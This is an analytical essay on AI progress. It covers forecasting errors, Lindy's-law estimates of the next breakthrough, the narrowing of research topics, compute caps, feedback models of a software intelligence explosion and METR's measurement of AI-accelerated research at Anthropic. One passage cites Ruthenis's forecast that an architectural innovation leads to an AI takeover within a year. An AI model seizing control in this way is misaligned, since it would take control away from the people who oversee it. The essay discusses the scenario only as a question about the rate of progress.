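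Other figures suggest that this change of emphasis had already begun. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed at around a trillion for three years while training compute kept rising, although the leading laboratories have stopped reporting their counts. One open model, OLMo 3.1 Think, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

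### Forecasts that were too slow

Most forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 underestimated AI progress. If current methods had been close to their limits, those forecasts should have been too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own as a member of a forecasting panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
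|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
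| AI solves an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had expected the company heads' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

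The researchers' forecast for mathematics, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences, was wrong by about 28 years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, though the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 prediction of rapid progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive.

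Todd's main mistake was underestimating the rate of progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between that trend and the old one, but the faster trend continued.

Forecasters did better over one year than over two, when most underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares results at the end of 2025 with the median forecasts from a survey. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were fairly close on most other tests, but were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60%, and the corrected result was 72.6%.

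These gains came without any publicly known change as large as the switch to transformers. The leading laboratories keep their designs secret, so they could have made such a change, but known methods explain at least part of the progress. Claims that a particular ability must wait for a new paradigm have therefore often been wrong, at least in mathematics and programming.

Conclusions about AGI are harder to draw, because answers in mathematics and programming are unusually easy to check. A model could solve famous open problems and still be unable to learn a new job from experience, the kind of ability Tworek thinks is missing. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

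### A 25% chance within three years

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI could still arrive soon even if the doubters are right that it needs something as new as the transformer. He uses *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the median estimate for the next comparable breakthrough is nine years from now.

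Alexander also gives a 25% chance of such a breakthrough within three years. This follows if today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last breakthrough and the next one. There is then a 25% chance that today falls in the final quarter of the gap. In that case, the nine years since the transformer make up at least three quarters of it, so the whole gap is at most 12 years and at most three remain. In general, the chance of a breakthrough within t years is

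1 − 9/(9 + t) = t/(9 + t)

With t = 3, this is 3/12, or 25%. The formula also gives a 25% chance that nothing comparable appears for 27 years, and the average waiting time is infinite. For a shift as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years.

The rule is useful mainly as an argument against complete confidence in either direction. The only information about AI it uses is one date, and the answer depends heavily on which date is chosen. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024.

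| Last event that counts | Years elapsed | Chance of another within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 5% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% |
| Chatbots (2022) | 4 | 43% |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% |

Small breakthroughs are more frequent, so the rule predicts another one sooner. The last row fits the view that AGI needs only one more advance like reasoning models, and one of the first two fits the view that deep learning was a wrong turn. Experts disagree about how big a breakthrough is needed. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

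A breakthrough of the right size may also not supply what AGI needs. If each one had an even chance of supplying it, the 25% would fall to about 12%. On the other hand, the assumption that nothing of that size has happened since 2017 is a guess. The transformer's full importance took several years to become clear, and a paper from 2024 or 2025 might look just as important by 2030.

Alexander also answers the objection that the easy discoveries come first, so each breakthrough should take longer than the last. He replies that fields attract more researchers over time, which tends to keep the intervals roughly constant, and that AI's workforce has grown unusually fast and will soon include AI systems. By one well-known estimate, research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. His reply is plausible, because the number of researchers would need to grow by only about 5.5%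 a year to offset that decline.

The other objection is that a new method takes years to become useful, as the transformer did before ChatGPT. Alexander thinks developers spent most of those years building larger models, and that they could now train a new design at full scale almost immediately. This seems too optimistic, because mixture of experts needed years of engineering before it worked well in very large models, and developers have barely adopted xLSTM despite its good results at moderate scale.

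He also doubts that a missing paradigm would interrupt progress. While language models keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to risk switching to something else. If the improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying ideas that researchers have already proposed, and then to resume scaling with whichever one works. This assumes that somebody has kept working on good alternatives while most of the field was improving transformers.

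### Do breakthroughs narrow the search?

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that fewer alternatives may be available than Alexander assumes. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, picked the ten most distinctive words in each abstract, and measured how unevenly each year's attention was spread over these words. They used the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every word gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a single word gets nearly all of it. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, the year of the transformer, and then rose to 0.33 by 2025.

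AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% during the same years. Lu and colleagues also sorted researchers into AI, systems and theory, and found that 54% of about 919,000 moves between these areas ended in AI. That share could have been close to 50% without any lasting shift, because a researcher has to leave AI before entering it again, but 54% means that entries to AI exceeded exits by at least 70,000.

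Lu and colleagues tracked ideas over time by treating each noun as an idea. A noun became established once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and "died" after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and after the transformer, then declined both times. The number of active nouns also rose after each breakthrough, but later fell below the ceiling that a growth curve predicted, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. They see early signs of a third decline among language models, but say the period since 2022 is too short to be sure.

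The evidence that attention has narrowed is stronger than the evidence that ideas have been exhausted. The team fitted a curve with six adjustable constants to each cycle, but the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly values. Such a curve can fit almost any series that short, so the comparison between the two declines is weak. The most recent counts may also be too low, because a noun counts as established only if it is still in use the following year.

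*Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) raises further doubts. Researchers can describe a new method in familiar words, or use a fashionable term without having discovered anything. Funding and computing power for AI also grew sharply during the same years, so the data can't show that the transformer caused the narrowing. Much industrial research is unpublished, which is a serious gap because companies now build the leading models.

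Even if attention has narrowed, that need not delay the next breakthrough. A fairly small number of researchers kept neural networks alive for decades when most of the field was working on other things. The absolute number of people working on alternatives may matter more than their share. If the number of papers doubles while the share outside AI falls from 60% to 45%, there are still 50% more papers outside AI than before.

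But Lu and colleagues weaken one step in Alexander's argument. He expects a growing workforce to offset the increasing difficulty of discovery, but ten thousand people working on variants of the same design search less widely than ten thousand with different ideas. They also note that neither citation patterns nor peer review can reliably identify the work that will start the next cycle. A company whose models stopped improving might therefore have many proposals but no quick way to pick the right one.

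### How much would a new architecture change?

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis forecast that sometime in the 2030s, one architectural innovation would lead to an AI takeover within about a year. In the comments, the AI researcher Thomas Kwa calculated that if the innovation came in 2033 and AI had made little progress towards that point since 2025, a single year would have to bring as much progress as the previous eight. The rate of progress would have to rise about eightfold, whereas the transformer had less than doubled the rate at which language models' predictions improved.

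Kwa thought another sequence was more likely, in which a somewhat different architecture might appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029 and then make AI progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He gave even odds that the next large architectural innovation would change the slope of the performance curve without causing a jump, and thought any jump could be quite small.

One earlier change of architecture is very little evidence for such a forecast. Reasoning models are a second case, though they kept the same architecture. The initial jump was small, as Kwa would have expected, but the best reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models had, which is more than he expected from a new architecture. So an incremental improvement in design can speed up progress more than the switch from LSTMs to transformers seems to have done.

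Ruthenis replied that the next important method would probably come from a line of research that is currently out of favour. The history of neural networks supports this, and so does the return of recurrent layers in hybrid models. But those layers came back as components of the existing design and brought no visible jump in performance.

One forecast is about design and the other is about performance, so they conflict only if an unfamiliar method must also bring an abrupt jump in performance. Ruthenis declined to settle that question by comparing AI with past technologies and preferred to reason about how AGI would work.

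### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson used studies of innovation to argue in 2018 that AI progress should be no more abrupt than progress in other fields. In most fields, he wrote, many small innovations provide most of the value, and computer science had so far followed the same pattern. He expected powerful AI to be spread across many organizations, because one team could leap far ahead of the others only if it found an unusually large improvement.

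Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson answered that a single large advance shouldn't change anyone's estimate much, just as one big earthquake is weak evidence of how often big earthquakes happen. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. A 2018 review in *Science* reported that citations are distributed in nearly the same way in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson reasoned that if a few large advances dominated AI, citations would be spread more unequally among AI papers than among papers in other fields, but he predicted that they would not be.

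In the data from Lu and colleagues, the Gini coefficient for citations in computer science rose from 0.60 before the transformer to a peak of 0.69 afterwards. If citations follow a lognormal curve, as the review suggests, the most-cited 10% of papers went from receiving roughly 46% of all citations to roughly 56%, and the top 1% went from roughly 13% to 19%.

This counts somewhat against Hanson's prediction, but it isn't the comparison he asked for. Lu and colleagues counted the citations that papers of all ages received each year, rather than comparing papers published in the same year, and they give no matching figures for other disciplines. Citations also attract more citations, so a famous paper can collect far more than its contribution deserves. Hanson suggested data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

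The experiments on efficiency partly fit Hanson's view. KataGo's gains came from many modest changes, as did the known improvements to the transformer's internals. But the step from LSTM to transformer was much larger than his general pattern would suggest, though its exact share of the total gain is uncertain.

Small innovations can also produce an abrupt result. One reader of Hanson's post pointed out that none of the many advances behind the first nuclear bomb produced an explosion on its own. Together, they raised the yield from nothing to about 20 kilotons of TNT. Counting innovations by size would not have helped anyone predict this jump.

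Hanson's conclusion about rival teams has held up better than his premise. Google invented and published the transformer, and other companies then built some of the most successful products based on it. DeepSeek matched o1 within about four months. Large advances have therefore not given any company a lasting monopoly, but this could change now that companies keep more of their methods secret.

### A paradigm that needs little compute

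Steven Byrnes expects a much more sudden change, in which a different paradigm eventually replaces language models and AI then becomes superintelligent very quickly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he connects this forecast to a disagreement about how quickly engineers can make a new method efficient. One view, which he loosely associates with Christiano, is that they soon get close to the best efficiency possible with the available data and hardware. The other is that they need thousands of person-years to find many improvements that together save orders of magnitude of compute.

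Engineers could take a new paradigm from its first working version to nearly its full potential in a short time. Byrnes thinks language models support this, because he finds so little improvement in the core learning algorithm since the transformer, but he doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence.

Byrnes's forecast also depends on two properties he expects the new paradigm to have. It would not get its abilities from training data, so developers would not need to spend years collecting better text. It would also need very little compute to go from a random starting point to AGI, which would let researchers test new versions far faster than they can with language models. Byrnes states these properties in the essay without arguing for them, and no current system has both. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it needed an enormous amount of compute to do so.

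Game-playing programs and image recognition also fit the opposing view better, because the first successful version in each field was very far from the limit of efficiency. Wu's fiftyfold reduction in compute with KataGo came within roughly three years of AlphaZero's publication, and the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. Byrnes mentions the image-recognition study as a case that might contradict him, but says he hadn't checked it.

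The rise could still be fast, though not instant. Wu had far fewer resources than the companies that now lead AI, and a large laboratory might find a similar set of improvements in months, especially if each experiment needed little computing power. The low computing requirement is therefore the most important premise in Byrnes's forecast, and the history of deep learning so far gives it little support.

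## What the pattern implies if compute is limited or AI does the research

Byrnes's forecast depends on how much compute research needs, and so do two more immediate questions. The first is how well a legal cap on the size of training runs would slow AI progress. In September 2026 Amodei urged the AI industry to improve its models more slowly, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A cap is one proposed way to do that, but its effect depends on how fast methods keep improving under it. The second question is how much AI systems will speed up progress as they take over more of the research. They will speed it up most if they can find improvements with little compute and test many at once.

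### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

Developers with less compute gain less from an improvement whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves on which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would therefore get about a sixth of the leader's gain from the transformer.

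A cap would have a similar effect over time. If nobody is allowed to train a larger model, the transformer's advantage stops growing, and measured progress in methods slows even if researchers have as many ideas as before.

Forethought estimated that, with the actual growth in compute, methods became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, a doubling about every 7 months. It estimated that the gain would have been 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months, if every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

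Both figures are based on the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. The curves in the current revision still give a roughly 160-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP, but the total gain at the 2023 frontier is only 3,360-fold. Progress at fixed compute is then about 60% of the measured rate instead of half, partly because this comparison ends two years earlier.

Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale together give a factor of 2.6 between 2017 and 2023, or one doubling about every four years. This probably understates the pace, because their experiments leave out better data and post-training. Patel and Han's experiment gives more direct evidence, since it held compute at 10^19 FLOP and included better data. They found a combined gain of about 15-fold between 2019 and 2025, which is a doubling every 18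 months on their benchmarks, and none of it came from the switch to transformers.

A cap on compute would probably slow progress in methods considerably without stopping it. The rate would depend on where the cap was set, since Forethought's 13-month figure applies only to runs of 10^18 FLOP.

### Capping compute or restricting research

Forethought draws two policy conclusions. The first is that a cap on training runs depends less on restricting research than its advocates have assumed. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so it would also ban some algorithmic research, even though it describes such bans as normally a bad idea.

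If efficiency tripled every year, developers under that cap would need about four years to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. They would need about seven years if efficiency doubled every 13 months, and ten if it doubled every 18 months. Distillation could shorten these times, because a cap on new training runs doesn't remove the larger models that already exist.

Forethought also considers the opposite policy, in which compute keeps growing while governments hold back research. A plan called *AI 2040* would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this to be less effective than people think, because scale-dependent improvements become harder to miss as runs get larger. If nobody had yet tried a transformer in 2026, a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of only 100 instead of 1,000,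 but the advantage would still be obvious.

Holding back research could also make progress less smooth. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, researchers would have gained a factor of about 350 at once if they had discovered the transformer in 2023 instead of 2017. Compute growing fourfold a year takes more than four years to increase that much.

These conclusions assume that future improvements will depend on scale as much as past ones did. The evidence that improvements depend on scale comes mostly from pretraining. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, and better data filtering is a counterexample.

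### A feedback loop with a threshold

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed supply of hardware. Better software lets the same hardware run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. The usual model describes this loop with a single number, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

Each doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the one before, but the researchers now get through 2^r times as much work in a month. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

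2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency, which means r is above 1. People call the result a *software intelligence explosion*. With r at 1.5, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings in 41 months. Real progress would hit some limit first, so the model describes only the start of the process.

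In his review for Epoch AI, Ho reports that estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. He points out that some are based on threefold yearly growth in efficiency, while his best guess is tenfold. Since r is proportional to the logarithm of that growth, his figure would roughly double those estimates. But he also notes that the estimates include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from research. If about half of the measured progress came from growing compute, as Forethought's comparison suggests, r falls by half and the two corrections roughly cancel. This calculation is very rough, because Forethought's comparison covers only pretraining, while Ho's tenfold rate also covers post-training.

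Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

### Which improvements could AI researchers find?

Small refinements suit automation. Wu's test runs for KataGo took about two days each, and no run had to wait for the result of another. A company with enough automated researchers and GPUs could test hundreds of such changes at once. The combined gain would probably be smaller than the sum of the gains measured separately, as it was for the transformer's refinements.

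Very small experiments may miss improvements whose advantage depends on scale, as the transformer's does. Conversely, many ideas look good in small tests but not in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If hardware is fixed and only large experiments give reliable answers, adding AI researchers doesn't help much, because they have to share the same few experiments.

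Small experiments can still give useful clues. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's steeper curve with runs that took three days on eight GPUs. An automated laboratory could search for steeper curves the same way and save its large runs for the best candidates. It would sometimes choose badly, because exponents measured at small scale may not hold at large scale.

Ho mentions other ways around the shortage of compute. AI researchers might discover many improvements that work at any scale, or one that scales extremely well. They might also make progress mainly through data, for example by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since otherwise people would already have found more of them. But nobody has yet searched for them with a vast number of researchers who are all as good as the best humans.

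Forethought's argument makes past progress a poorer guide in both directions. Each increase in scale may let researchers detect improvements they couldn't have detected before, so progress at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence about what they could find at 10^27. If the feedback loop began only after training runs had grown to 10^32 FLOP, there might be far more to discover. Forethought compares this to organizations, where there is probably more to gain from organizing 10,000 people well than from organizing ten. It is uncertain about the overall effect on the chance of an explosion.

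### Anthropic's acceleration

The best evidence about automated research inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main finding, a roughly twofold speed-up, applies to well-specified tasks.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

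Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

The result depends on which models the analysis includes. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's released models could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, followed by progress at the old rate. The company's unreleased models don't fit that history because they continue along the steeper line.

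METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which improvements AI found or how much each contributed.

Human researchers made at least one large step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic interviewed the researchers to confirm this but won't describe their advances, which could be a new method or a collection of refinements. Anthropic's account fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in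 late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the figure of 80%. Training compute is only part of what a company uses, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

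In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the combined speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If AI's 80% share includes the effect of this extra compute, labour accounts for only 44 of those 80 percentage points. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

How to divide the credit between AI and compute is partly a matter of definition. The extra experiments would have been less useful without AI to design and run them, so AI could reasonably get some of the credit given to compute. It matters more for policy that research compute seems to limit progress. Tadepalli concludes that the argument favours regulations that restrict research compute. A cap on individual training runs wouldn't necessarily restrict it, because a company could still run any number of smaller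 experiments.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

Besides writing and running code, AI research involves deciding which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them, a skill researchers call *taste*. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill with eight research tasks, such as choosing training text or fine-tuning a model. The AI system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed AI system wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU.

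Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding assistant, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. A system that matches that attempt's score in half the GPU time has a *compute multiplier* of 2. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

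The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every 3 months, so recent models have become much quicker at reaching good results. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the compute they used, has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

These tasks suit AI because they provide a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data used for checking progress on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The strongest experts were also better at judging whether a result was real. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

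### Refinements or new methods?

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system search the literature for precedents and then sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. It sorted the experts' submissions the same way.

| Class | Meaning | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | An existing recipe with different settings | 20% |
| Composed | A new combination of published parts | 72% |
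| Modified | At least one part with a changed structure | 8% |
| Invented | At least one part with no precedent | 0% |

None of the models' 540 submissions counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from their most successful attempts. Tuning was most common in the less efficient attempts, and composition was most common in the more efficient ones. Submissions that counted as modified were rare until recent models.

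So the AI systems were refining and recombining known methods. But the experts didn't invent anything either, so the result doesn't show that AI is less original than people. Forty hours on one GPU may also be too little to develop a new method. Recombination can still be very valuable, since the first AlphaGo and o1 would probably count as "composed" or "modified" on this scale.

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend may slow if further progress requires more original ideas. They didn't test whether models can pick worthwhile problems.

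### How far could the acceleration go?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes METR's findings as a sign that very fast progress may be close. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a less extreme extrapolation by Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

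METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the published evidence doesn't establish that progress will keep compounding. METR's interval for the speed-up is wide, and a company can double its rate of progress once without entering a feedback loop with r above 1.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their results would imply for the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. With the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters, improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate in 51% of simulations. With TasteVal's faster trend, the figure is 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They assume that the trend continues, that it also holds for the large parallel experiments at leading companies, and that models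 improve equally fast at choosing problems.

A 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, suggests a stricter test. Progress in algorithms can sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index increases effective research effort by about 17%. The paper estimates the increase at about 9%, not counting better taste. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, taste makes experiments about 16% more productive per point. If AI directed all the experiments and no money went to human researchers, this would be enough for self-sustaining progress across most of the range of values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

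But if a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and it doesn't sustain itself at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.
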